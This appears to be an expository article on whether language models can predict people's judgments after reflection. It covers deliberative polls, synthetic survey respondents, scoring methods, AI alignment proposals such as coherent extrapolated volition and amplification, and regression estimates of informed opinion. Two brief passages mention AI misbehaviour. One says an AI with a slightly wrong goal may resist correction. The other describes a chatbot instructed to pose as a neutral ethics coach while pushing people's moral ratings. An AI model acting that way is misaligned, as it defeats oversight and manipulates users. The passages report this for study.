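# Language models as predictors of people's judgments after reflection

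## What it means to predict a judgment after reflection

People often change their answer to a question after they have had time to think, learned something new, or talked with someone who disagrees. Researchers have begun to test whether a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can predict the changed answer, which would avoid the wait and expense of getting it from people. Some simulate whole panels of citizens, while others try to imitate one particular person. Some AI developers would like to use the predictions to train further models.

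Suppose a rater is scoring a chatbot's answers from 0 to 10, and one of them explains whether a tenant may withhold rent over a broken boiler. The answer is fluent and cites a statute, so after half a minute she gives it an 8. She then spends twenty minutes checking it, finds that the statute covers a different kind of tenancy, and lowers her score to 3. The 8 is her *immediate judgment* and the 3 is her *reflected judgment*. The kind of reflection also needs to be stated (here, twenty minutes of checking alone), because an hour's discussion with other raters might have led her to a different score. Her *shift* is the reflected judgment minus the immediate one, or −5.

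Developers want the 3 because they use ratings to train models. In one common method, they fit a *reward model*, which learns from human preference labels to score outputs, and then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. If most of the labels are like the 8, the chatbot gets better at writing answers that look good in a half-minute inspection. Pollsters want judgments after reflection because many people will answer a survey question about nuclear power without ever having thought about it, and a government looking for guidance may care more about what they would say after they had.

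At the speeds above, one reflected score takes as much of the rater's time as forty quick ones. Polling is expensive even without reflection. *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article on the website of the radio station AM 920 The Answer, reports that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. So *reflected labels*, meaning reflected judgments recorded as training or test data, are scarce, and it is tempting to have a model predict them.

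### Three targets

"Predicting reflected judgment" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

One target of prediction is what a particular rater will say in twenty minutes. A researcher can check the forecast by asking her then.

The prediction can also be about a population, such as how Danes would answer a question about pensions after a weekend of briefings and discussion. A researcher can test this by running the weekend with a random sample of Danes and comparing their answers with the prediction. Applying the result to the Danes who stayed at home requires the same inference from a sample that every poll relies on.

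The last target is an idealized judgment, the one the rater would make if she knew every relevant fact, had unlimited time and made no reasoning errors. Nobody has been in that position, so there is no actual judgment to compare the forecast with.

Success at predicting the judgments of individuals and populations bears on the ideal only by extrapolation. If a model accurately predicts how twenty minutes of checking changes raters' scores, we have some reason to trust its predictions about twenty minutes of checking. Twenty hours might push the scores further in the same direction, or our rater might find a court ruling in the third hour that extends the statute to her kind of tenancy, and go back up to 7. Data from the first twenty minutes can't establish whether more reflection would keep moving scores in the same direction.

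### What happens to opinions in a deliberative poll

The best-developed way to collect reflected judgments from a population is the *deliberative poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised. Organisers recruit a representative group and survey it. They hand out briefing materials that balance the arguments for and against each proposal, and put people into small groups to discuss them. The groups draw up questions for a panel of experts, who answer in front of everyone. Then the participants take the same survey again. In the better designs, a control group takes both surveys without taking part in the deliberation.

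*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analyses two large online polls of this sort, hosted on Stanford's deliberation platform in collaboration with Meta. The 2022 poll covered safety and governance in the "metaverse", Meta's name for shared virtual worlds, and had 6,342 deliberating participants in 32 countries and 6,101 controls. The 2023 poll covered generative AI and had 1,529 deliberating participants and 1,094 controls. Participants met in rooms of roughly five to twelve, where an automated moderator gave each speaker up to 45 seconds at a time. Everyone rated dozens of statements from 0 to 10 before and after the discussions.

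The usual summaries of such an event are the average shift and the change in how far apart people stand. Neither can register who moved. Imagine a panel with half its members at 8 and half at 2. If every supporter turned sceptic and every sceptic turned supporter, the average would stay at 5, the spread would stay the same, and everyone in the room would have changed their mind. Goyal and colleagues wanted a number for this kind of reshuffling, which they call opinion mixing, and they used a standard statistic, Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. Take every possible pair of participants. In each pair, see whether the person who was more favourable before is still the more favourable one after. Then

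τ = (share of pairs that keep their order) − (share of pairs that flip).

τ is 1 when every pair of panel members keeps the same order, even if the whole panel moves up by the same amount. It is 0 when as many pairs switch order as keep it.

On the median question in 2022, τ was 0.248 among people who deliberated, which means about 62% of pairs kept their order and 38% flipped. Some of the flips are pairs that started tied, since the researchers broke ties at random. Among the controls, τ was 0.296, or about 65% and 35%. In 2023, τ was 0.327 for deliberators and 0.385 for controls. Deliberators reshuffled more than controls on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023.

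People in the control group, who read no briefing and joined no discussion, traded places nearly as much as those who did. Some of them presumably reconsidered on their own, but much of the switching probably comes from having to pick a whole number between 0 and 10 about the metaverse on two different days. Deliberation added two or three flipped pairs in every hundred.

Discussion also didn't reliably bring people together. In 2022, disagreement, which Goyal and colleagues measured as the variance of the answers, grew on 28 of the 71 questions among deliberators but on only 2 among controls. A forecaster who assumed that discussion produces consensus would have been wrong on about two questions in five. Some people also have no immediate judgment to shift from. In 2022, "no opinion" responses fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among those who deliberated. The measures above leave these people out,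 but a forecast of a whole population's judgments after reflection has to include them.

The researchers had both surveys and transcripts for a third event, a 2021 poll with 617 participants from American colleges. They used a language model to code 6,232 statements as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supporting (2) the proposal under discussion. When a room's statements averaged one unit more supportive, its participants shifted 1.60 points further towards the proposal on the 0–10 scale. Participants who said nothing on the topic shifted 1.19 points further. The link was stronger where speakers backed up their positions with examples, but bringing up new points made no measurable difference.

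This is a correlation, and people may have argued for views they had already formed from the briefing materials. But if the arguments had any influence, a participant's judgment after reflection depends on which room the organisers happened to put her in, and no amount of data about her would predict that. Across a hundred rooms, these chance differences mostly cancel out, which is one reason to expect populations to be easier to forecast than individuals.

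### Ways of asking a model

The simplest approach is a direct forecast, in which the researcher describes the question, the group and the kind of reflection, and asks the model to predict the numerical result. The model can use anything it learned in training. If the event took place before then, that may include the published result, so a good direct forecast of an old poll can be recall.

A *persona prompt* tells the model to answer as a person with a stated age, politics or other traits. The researcher repeats this with many personas and tallies the replies like a survey. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rate how warmly each persona felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, but the individual ratings varied less than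 real people's. To predict a judgment after reflection, a researcher can add the briefing materials to the prompt and ask the persona the same question again.

A persona with enough detail about one real person is called a *digital twin*. The polling company Gallup has been building agents from in-depth interviews with members of its panel and their survey answers, then prompting the agents to predict how people might respond to new questions.

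Researchers can also simulate the discussion itself by having many personas receive the briefing, exchange messages, and answer the survey again. This is appealing because the reflected opinion comes from something like the real procedure, without asking the model for it directly. But copying the steps may not reproduce their effect. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes a case in which six models all gave the correct answer when asked directly what a real South Korean panel had recommended, which was to resume work on a nuclear plant, but the panels they simulated all ended up in favour of halting it.

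Finally, a researcher can *fine-tune* a model, or train it further, on pairs of real immediate and reflected judgments. This bases the predictions on evidence of how people's judgments actually change. But it uses up the scarce labels that the model was supposed to save, and the model learns only about the kind of reflection that produced the data.

Direct forecasts suit populations and digital twins suit individuals, though researchers mix them freely. Any of these methods will just as easily produce a number for what someone would think under ideal conditions, but there is no actual judgment to score it against.

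### Scoring a forecast

Ten people rate a proposal and then discuss it for an hour. Eight keep their original rating, and two raise theirs by 2 points each. The average shift is 0.4 points.

Any forecast first has to beat the *no-change baseline*, which predicts that everyone will repeat their immediate judgment. The usual measure is *mean absolute error*, the average distance between predicted and actual answers. The baseline is exactly right for eight people and 2 points off for each of the other two, so its mean absolute error is 4/10 = 0.40.

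If a model has learned the average shift exactly and predicts that everyone moves up by 0.4, it is off by 0.4 for each of the eight people who didn't move and by 1.6 for each of the two who did. Its average error is (8 × 0.4 + 2 × 1.6)/10 = 0.64. The model predicts the group's average shift perfectly, but it predicts individual judgments less accurately than a forecast that ignores the discussion.

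Simulated panels can easily produce a third forecast, in which two people move up by 2 points, but they are the wrong two people.

| Forecast | Error in the average | Mean absolute error per person | Mean squared error per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Everyone moves up 0.4 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| The wrong two people move up 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

The wrong-two forecast has the right average, the right number of people changing their minds and the right size of change, but it is the least accurate of the forecasts about individuals. It might satisfy a pollster, but it would not satisfy a developer who wants to replace one rater's hasty 8 with her considered 3.

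The table includes the last column because the ranking depends on how error is measured. If errors are squared before averaging, which gives large misses more weight, predicting that everyone moves by 0.4 beats the no-change baseline. Absolute error favours predicting the median change, which is zero in this group, while squared error favours predicting the mean change. So readers can't learn much from the claim that a model "beats the no-change baseline" unless they know which error measure the researchers used and whether they computed it for individuals or for averages.

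People are also inconsistent, and that limits how accurate any predictor can appear. Suppose researchers go back to the ten a week later, with no further discussion, and two of them now give an answer 1 point away from their reflected judgment. On average the group misses its own answers by 0.2. A model with a mean absolute error of 0.2 would then be doing about as well at predicting these people as they do at repeating themselves. This is the *retest ceiling*. (It isn't quite a hard limit. The second answer wobbles too, and a model that predicted each person's typical answer could do slightly better than a retest.)

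Researchers often report a model's accuracy as a fraction of the rate at which people repeat their own answers. This fraction is always higher than the raw score. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites a study in which digital twins of over 1,000 people reached 85% on this relative measure for the General Social Survey, a standard American questionnaire. If those people had repeated their own answers 80% of the time, for example, the twins would have matched them on 68% of questions.

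Inconsistent answers are a bigger problem for predicting a shift than for predicting a single answer, because a shift is the difference between two of them. Someone who happens to pick an unusually high number the first time will tend to pick a lower one the second time, whether or not they reflect in between. Goyal and colleagues measured this tendency as the correlation between people's starting answers and their later changes, with the sign reversed. In 2022 it was 0.591 for deliberators and 0.582 for controls. Squaring these correlations shows that starting answers alone account for about a third of the variation in individual change in both groups.

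A model could therefore learn only to nudge extreme answers inwards, yet beat the no-change baseline on squared error and appear to have learned how deliberation changes people's answers. Researchers can test for this by running the same model on a control group that answered the survey twice without deliberating. If the model predicts the control group's changes as well as it predicts those of people who deliberated, what it has learned isn't about deliberation.

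### How well models reproduce unreflected opinion

A model that simulates a deliberating public must first predict people's immediate judgments accurately. This should be the easier step, because there are many published polls to learn from.

The most prominent recent test comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that compared AI-generated survey data with high-quality polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., September 2026) concluded that synthetic surveys built on digital twins estimate public opinion poorly and are especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter on how well synthetic samples replicate public opinion also found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal when real people are divided.

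That fits with the low variation that Bisbee and colleagues saw in ChatGPT's personas two years earlier, but it is harder to reconcile with their finding that the averages were close. The choice of questions may explain the difference. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tried four approaches popular in the polling industry. One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people planned to vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. More data and bigger models didn't help.

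That report comes from Verasight, a firm that sells surveys of people and so has an interest in the answer. The same conflict of interest applies to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, but its design is harder to fault because it checked the predictions against later election results, which no model could have memorised. Over 14 races, the synthetic data had a root mean square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, against 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. This measure weights large misses more heavily. The synthetic data did worse, though not by a huge amount, and the human polls weren't very accurate either.

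However, *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study in which one synthetic platform's results closely matched those of seven online sampling services. The study, led from the London School of Economics and New York University, used responses from 7,755 people in the UK. So a good match is possible, at least for one platform and one set of questions, though matching other online samples is a less demanding test than matching an election result.

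Models in late 2026 seem able to reproduce opinions that pollsters have measured many times, but they become unreliable as the questions get less familiar. This is a particular problem for predicting judgments after reflection, because few pollsters have measured them, and on most subjects none have. The faults that Pew found would also be more harmful in a simulated discussion, because the personas would have little to disagree about if nearly all of them began with the same answer.

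If a model's estimate of people's immediate judgments is off by a dozen points, its prediction of their judgments after reflection will be off by the same amount, even if it gets a shift of two or three points exactly right. A researcher can avoid this error by collecting the immediate judgments from real people, which costs less than collecting their judgments after reflection, and asking the model to predict only the shift.

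## Proposals to guide AI by predicted reflected judgment

For more than twenty years, researchers worried about the dangers of advanced AI have proposed that an AI should choose its actions by predicting what people would think after reflection. A capable system that simply obeys will carry out an instruction even when the person who gave it was mistaken or forgot to mention something important. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) defines human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". The proposals differ on who should reflect, for how long and with what help.

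### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and mistakenly asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A follows his instruction but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for what Fred would want if he knew better, and *extrapolation* for working that out.

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI predicts what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. It then acts where those wishes agree.

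Wanting to be a better person can change what someone wishes for, even if they already know the relevant facts. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. Fred actually hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If the hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky expected many of these predictions to be unreliable. The AI would track how many ways a person's wishes might turn out (*spread*), how far they contradict each other (*muddle*), and how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today (*distance*). A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Later in the same essay, he removed these weighing rules from the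 starting design because they could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. CEV was mainly meant to find out what humanity would want to run in its place.

### Indirect normativity and approval

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term *indirect normativity* covers any scheme that specifies what is good by describing how to find out. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on a website of technical explanations, writes one version as a formula for the value of a possible world w:

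U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealized process of reflection.

The AI picks the action with the highest expected U. But the formula leaves the idealized process undefined, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to define it in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). His definition places an exact computer emulation of one person in a simulated environment with vast computing resources, lets it reflect, and adopts whatever values it eventually settles on. Nobody has to run the emulation, because the AI only has to estimate what the emulation would conclude, much as a mathematician can estimate a number without computing every digit. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution to controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously end terribly.

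In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed the *approval-directed agent*, which estimates how highly one particular person, its overseer, would rate each available action if she considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. "At length" might mean a few hours. The overseer has to judge only the next action and can actually spend that time on it, so researchers can compare the predicted rating with her real one.

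The way the overseer rates actions can change what the agent does, even if her opinion about which action is best stays the same. Suppose the agent must choose between a bridge and a slower detour. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and assumes the overseer knows whether it will. If she always gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so the agent takes the bridge. If she instead gives a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0 and the detour 0.999, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent takes the detour.

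Christiano expected failures of this design to be less severe than failures of one with a fixed goal. If the overseer rates carelessly, the agent will act carelessly, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal may have a reason to resist correction. But the agent can't do better than its overseer's judgment, so in chess it would play the moves she thinks are good.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

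To get around that limit, Christiano proposed strengthening the overseer along with the agent. In *iterated distillation and amplification*, a person answers hard questions with help from copies of a model, and researchers train a new model to predict her answers. One cycle might go like this for the question "May this tenant withhold rent until the landlord fixes the boiler?"

1. **Amplification.** The overseer has an hour and several copies of a model, M0, that can handle simple legal questions. She asks one copy what kind of tenancy the contract creates and another which statute covers it. Others look up whether heating counts as an essential repair, what notice the tenant must give, and whether any court has ruled on a similar case. Two of the replies clash, so she asks again. She concludes that the tenant may withhold rent, but only after giving written notice.
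2. **Distillation.** She does the same for many other questions. Researchers train a model, M1, to predict her final answer from the question alone, in seconds.
3. **Repetition.** She now gets copies of M1 and takes on something harder, such as how the city should reform its rules on withheld rent. When she asks M1 a sub-question about notice periods, she gets back roughly what she would have concluded after an hour with M0.

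If she always spent an hour and asked five sub-questions, and the predictions were perfect, an answer from M1 would represent one hour of her thought. Her answer with M1's help would represent 1 + 5 × 1 = 6 hours, the next cycle's 1 + 5 × 6 = 31, and the fourth cycle's 156. Every training label came from an hour that someone actually spent, although no one has spent 156 hours on the question. Pace's *Humans Consulting HCH* describes the ideal that this procedure approximates, in which a person can consult a simulation of herself, who can consult another, and so on without end.

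An earlier version of the loop, Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, gives the person a few days per question. The predictor answers 99% of questions by predicting what she would say. The other 1% of the time, she works through a training question herself, consulting the predictor, and her answer is added to its training data. If J stands for the predictor's answers and R(J) for the answers she reaches when she can consult J, then J = R(J) means that this kind of reflection would no longer change the answers.

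All of this depends on the distillation step, in which a model predicts the result of slow thinking. Owain Evans and his collaborators later built a dataset to test whether machine learning can make such predictions. Their aim, as stated in Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment*, was to develop agents that take the action people would most approve of after slow judgment.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose relying much more on real people. They object that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) treats humans as black boxes whose wishes an AI must simulate, and they prefer to collect what people care about in a form that anyone can inspect.

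They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider. If a participant opened with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices the participant had made and what they had paid attention to at the time. It then wrote up the answer as a *values card*, which the participant could edit. One card was about whether the chatbot can help the girl find wiser and more experienced people in her life.

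In the next stage, GPT-4 wrote short stories about a fictional person who moves from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and voted on whether the person in each had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers then chose the top values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if people judge it wiser than other high-scoring values.

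The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had a fair place in the graph, even if others had voted a different value wiser. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier report on the OpenAI-funded trial, *OpenAI x DFT*, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking. People evidently liked it, which is a reason to call the process legitimate, but they can also feel well represented by a graph that ranks the wrong values first.

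The best evidence that the graph finds wisdom concerns a value named "Informed Autonomy". Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. This was the value those participants expressed most often, in 22% of the conversations. As more votes came in, it rose to the top by PageRank, while its rank by direct votes slipped slightly. A method that picks up relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts beforehand should produce this pattern. But 22% is only about 13 people here, and the evidence covers one value on one question.

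The stories are a bigger worry. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write each one so that the change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that the model's bias could affect the votes. Some of the arrows may therefore reflect how persuasively GPT-4 argued. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) strengthens this concern. In that experiment, people rated an immoral event from 1 to 9 and then discussed it for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to act as a neutral ethics coach while pushing low ratings up and high ratings down. Researchers could check the moral graph by having a model write each story in both directions, showing the two versions to different people, and keeping only the arrows whose direction doesn't depend on the version shown.

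*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) includes the moral graph in a larger programme for aligning AI and institutions together, and presents it as a way to filter out ideological slogans and identify a group's wisest values. The 2024 study did not train a model. According to Klingefjord's *Wise AI*, a $5,550 grant then went towards fine-tuning an open-source model, but no results from a model trained on the graph seem to have appeared.

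### Whether reflection has one endpoint

All of these proposals face a problem if the same person could reach quite different conclusions through reflection. Suppose one identical twin spends ten years in a seminary and the other spends them in a philosophy department. Each might end up confident that she is the wiser one, and there would be no single answer for an AI to predict about what they "would think after reflection". Even over an afternoon, opinions in the 2021 college poll that Goyal and colleagues analysed moved with the arguments people happened to hear in their room. Starting points differ even more between cultures, and *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist curious about the long-run behaviour of a mathematical grid.

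Yudkowsky anticipated that a person's reflection could go several ways. In those cases, CEV records a wide spread of outcomes, and the AI is supposed to leave the matter open. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes these outcomes as *reflective equilibria*, sets of views that further reflection would not change. The AI would consider all the equilibria that humanity might reach and act on whatever has the most coherent support among them. That works if most paths of reflection lead to overlapping conclusions, as they probably do on whether to turn the solar system into paperclips. It gives little guidance on abortion or the treatment of animals if reflection leads to different conclusions on them. If different starting designs led to different stable results, Yudkowsky was willing to accept any of them that made a good place to live, which requires a standard of "good" from outside the process.

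Designers could also rule out bad ways of changing a person's mind. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lets the imagined person consider more arguments only "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain". Nearly everyone would accept that rule, but people disagree about which arguments break it. A believer may think that the philosophy department hacked the second twin's brain, so the designers would have to decide what counts as hacking before the reflection starts.

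Christiano's approach was to keep reflection short. A few hours of thought under normal conditions can't take a person very far from her present values, whereas an emulation that thinks for ages in a strange environment might decide that it lives in a simulation and stop caring about the real world. But short reflection also leaves people closer to their present mistakes. The Arbital essay on considered judgment says that a four-year-old's considered views on political economy would be no better than his first reaction, however often he consulted himself. It expresses the hope that adults are past some threshold that the child is below, since they know to ask how to approach a question.

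### Small errors and missing checks

Even with a single endpoint, a model might not predict it accurately. In the example of the overseer with five sub-questions, suppose that each model's prediction is wrong 1% of the time and that any wrong sub-answer makes the final answer wrong. An answer from M1 depends on one prediction and is right 99% of the time. By the second cycle, an answer depends on 6 predictions, and the chance that all of them are right is 94%. That chance falls to 73% by the third cycle, with 31 predictions, and to 21% by the fourth, with 156.

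She can counter this by asking each sub-question three times in different words and taking the majority answer. If the errors are independent, a 1% error rate on single answers falls to about 0.03%, and the error rate of the final answer stays near 1.2% however many cycles she runs. The Arbital essay compares this to error correction in computing, and says that the outcome depends on whether each check fixes more mistakes than it introduces. But copies of one model are likely to misread a statute in the same way, so she could take three matching wrong answers as confirmation.

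The essay's first design trained the predictor on random questions, nearly all of which would be gibberish. A predictor could average 99.999% accuracy on those and still be wrong on every question that anyone wanted answered. The revised design trains the predictor on the kind of questions that the system has to answer.

There is still no way to look up the right answer for CEV or for Christiano's emulation. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. But he pointed out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including some changes we now regard as moral progress. A judge with today's values could veto an outcome because it is terrible or because it is better than she can appreciate, and she might not be able to tell which.

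For approval-directed agents and the early cycles of amplification, the overseer can do a more ordinary check by spending the hour on each question in a random sample and comparing her answers with the model's. But for the 156-hour answer, she can check only the last hour herself and must trust the five answers she was given.

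## Regression estimates of what a better-informed public would think

Eight years before Yudkowsky described coherent extrapolated volition, the political scientist Larry Bartels estimated how Americans would have voted for president if they had known more about politics. He used surveys that researchers had already conducted after each election.

At the time, many political scientists thought that ignorance did little harm because voters could make up for it with shortcuts. In one of their examples, President Gerald Ford tried to eat a tamale without taking off the cornhusk wrapper. Samuel Popkin, a defender of shortcuts, called familiarity with a voter's culture an easy test of whether a candidate can relate to that voter. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels says he has no idea whether Mexican American voters would have been right to conclude from this mistake that Ford cared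 less about their concerns than Ronald Reagan, his primary opponent, and he doesn't think Popkin knows either.

His 1996 study used survey data to test two claims without judging each shortcut separately. The first is that shortcuts work, so people who know little about politics vote like otherwise similar people who know a lot. The second is that even if shortcuts don't work for individuals, the mistakes cancel out across millions of voters.

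### The equation and a small example

The researcher needs a survey that records people's opinions and traits and includes a short quiz about politics. Take one yes-or-no question and one trait, whether the person is a tenant. Let D be 1 for tenants and 0 for homeowners, and let K be the share of quiz questions the person got right, from 0 to 1. The regression finds the numbers a, b, c and d that best fit

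probability of saying yes = a + bD + cK + d(D × K).

Here a is the support among homeowners who got every quiz question wrong, and b is how much higher support is among tenants who also got every question wrong. Moving from the lowest quiz score to the highest changes homeowners' support by c and tenants' support by c + d. The last term, the *interaction*, lets the relationship between knowledge and support differ between the two groups. Without it, the equation would imply that learning about politics changes tenants' and homeowners' support by the same amount.

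The researcher then sets K to 1 for everyone, leaves D as it is, and averages the predictions:

informed support = average over all respondents of (a + bD + c + dD).

Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Political Knowledge*, calls the gap between the estimated opinion of a better-informed public and actual opinion by its usual name, the *information effect*. It is an estimated shift in opinion, although nobody in the data has reflected. Published studies include several traits in the regression, and for yes-or-no questions they usually use a curve to convert the regression's sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

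Suppose a survey of 600 homeowners and 400 tenants asks whether the law should let tenants withhold rent until the landlord makes repairs. The fitted numbers are a = 0.50, b = 0.10, c = −0.20 and d = 0.30.

| | Homeowners | Tenants | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score (K) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Support now | 0.50 − 0.20 × 0.6 = 38% | 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 63% | 48% |
| Predicted support at K = 1 | 0.50 − 0.20 = 30% | 0.60 + 0.10 = 70% | 46% |
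| Estimated shift | −8 points | +7 points | −2 points |

Both groups' opinions shift by a fair amount, but in opposite directions, so opinion among the public as a whole barely changes. The 7-point shift among tenants is also a net figure, and the equation doesn't show which tenants would switch.

Counting only the people with a perfect quiz score would be simpler. In an article for *Episteme*, Ahlstrom-Vij repeats the political scientist Scott Althaus's objection that this mostly removes people from particular demographic groups, whose needs and values the remaining people may not share. Suppose 120 of the homeowners and 20 of the tenants had perfect scores. Support among those 140 people would be about 36%, ten points below the regression's estimate, mainly because this method excludes nearly all the tenants, while the regression keeps them at 40% of the public.

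Only 20 of the surveyed tenants are fully informed, and an estimate based on them alone would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The regression narrows that margin by also using the other 380 tenants to fit a line, but this makes the estimate more accurate only if opinion changes with knowledge in roughly the way the line assumes.

### What the estimates found

Bartels studied the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He estimated that incumbents did almost 5 percentage points better than they would have if voters had been fully informed, and that Democrats did almost 2 points better. So the shortcuts voters used did not make up for their lack of information, and their mistakes did not cancel out in the overall vote.

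In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), Althaus applied the method to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies. He concluded that opinion surveys often misrepresent the mix of voices in a society because people on average know little about politics and some groups know much less than others. In a 2003 book, he estimated the average gap between actual and informed opinion at 6.5 points. His simulated public was more dovish on foreign policy and less conservative on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on morality and the proper limits of government. A gap of 6.5 points can reverse a majority only when the original split is closer than about 56 to 44, but Althaus found that the correction changed the collective preference on nearly half of the questions about governance.

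Effects on elections elsewhere have mostly been smaller. Ahlstrom-Vij's literature survey includes six Canadian elections with an average effect of 2.3 points, and full information would probably have changed the outcome of one. It also includes six Swedish elections, two of which would probably have turned out differently. He estimates a 4.3-point change in support for Remain in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, based on a British Election Study survey of 30,842 people and holding gender, age, income, ethnicity and education constant.

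"Fully informed" means much less in these studies than the phrase suggests. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (Althaus 2003) cites the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, who defined people's interests as what they would prefer with perfect information, including what they would learn by living through the consequences of each option. But in the referendum estimate, anyone who answered four true-or-false questions correctly counts as fully informed. A typical fact for such a quiz is that the House of Commons has more than 100 members.

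### Would the uninformed come to think like the informed?

The method depends on one assumption. Among people with the same measured traits, those who know little would, if they learned more, come to hold on average the opinions of those who already know a lot. In symbols, for every starting level of knowledge k,

average opinion if K became 1, for people with traits D and K = k
= average opinion now, for people with traits D and K = 1.

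The survey measures only the second line. Collecting more responses would shrink that line's margin of error but would not show that the two lines are equal.

The regression estimate may differ from what people would think if they were better informed, because informed people are unusual in ways that the survey didn't record. Perhaps most tenants who know a lot about politics started following housing policy after a landlord refused to fix their boiler. Their 70% support would then come from that experience, and a tenant with a good landlord could learn everything they know without coming to share their view.

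Partisanship raises the same problem on a larger scale. People who know more about politics tend to be more partisan, and researchers disagree about why. Ahlstrom-Vij describes a 2006 study in which Taber and Lodge argue that knowledge helps people argue against facts they dislike. The philosopher Michael Hannon suggests that partisanship comes first, and leads people both to learn about politics and to reason in their own side's favour. If Hannon is right, the regression assigns uninformed people the opinions of committed partisans, which they might never form by taking a course in politics. A researcher could hold party loyalty fixed too, but some people would change party if they knew more, and the estimate would then leave out how that change affects their opinions.

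The quiz is another weak point. Arthur Lupia, a political scientist who thinks voters can manage with little information, asks what good it does a random citizen to know the name of the Chief Justice. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that the quiz works like a medical test. Knowing the name is neither necessary nor sufficient for voting well, but people who follow politics tend to know it, so the question helps to identify them. He cites research showing that tests with as few as five questions do about as well as longer ones.

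This is a good defence of using the quiz to identify informed people. It supports the counterfactual less well, because teaching someone the name of the Chief Justice presumably wouldn't change her opinion about rent. Setting K to 1 has to represent everything that usually comes with a high score, which might be years of reading the news, so the regression predicts a judgment after some unknown amount of learning. A short quiz can also be passed by luck, since a person who guesses on four true-or-false questions has a 1 in 16 chance of full marks. If many people guess, the "fully informed" group will include some who know very little, which will tend to make the estimated shift too small.

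General knowledge can also miss the facts that matter for a particular policy. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) found that many Americans would hold different political views if they knew facts such as whether crime is rising or falling and how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. He also found that measures of general political knowledge don't adequately capture this effect. A person can correctly answer every question about how Congress works and still be wrong about crime, and setting her K to 1 doesn't correct that mistake.

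Part of Gilens's evidence came from randomized experiments within surveys. When researchers randomly choose who receives a fact, tenants who receive it are no more likely than other tenants to have had a bad landlord, which largely removes the problem of unmeasured differences. But each set of facts requires a new survey, and somebody has to choose the facts.

Finally, the simulated citizens never talk to each other. In *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, Sanders studied a three-day deliberative poll held just before the European Parliament elections of June 2009. Compared with a control group, participants became more liberal on immigration, greener on climate change and more favourable to the European Union. Sanders tested five explanations, including greater knowledge, the quality of the discussion and pressure to conform within small groups. A regression on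 quiz scores estimates only the effect of knowledge. If its results differ from those of a deliberative poll, it may have missed the effect of hearing good arguments, but also that of conformity, which few people would want in an estimate of informed opinion.

### A comparison with a deliberative poll

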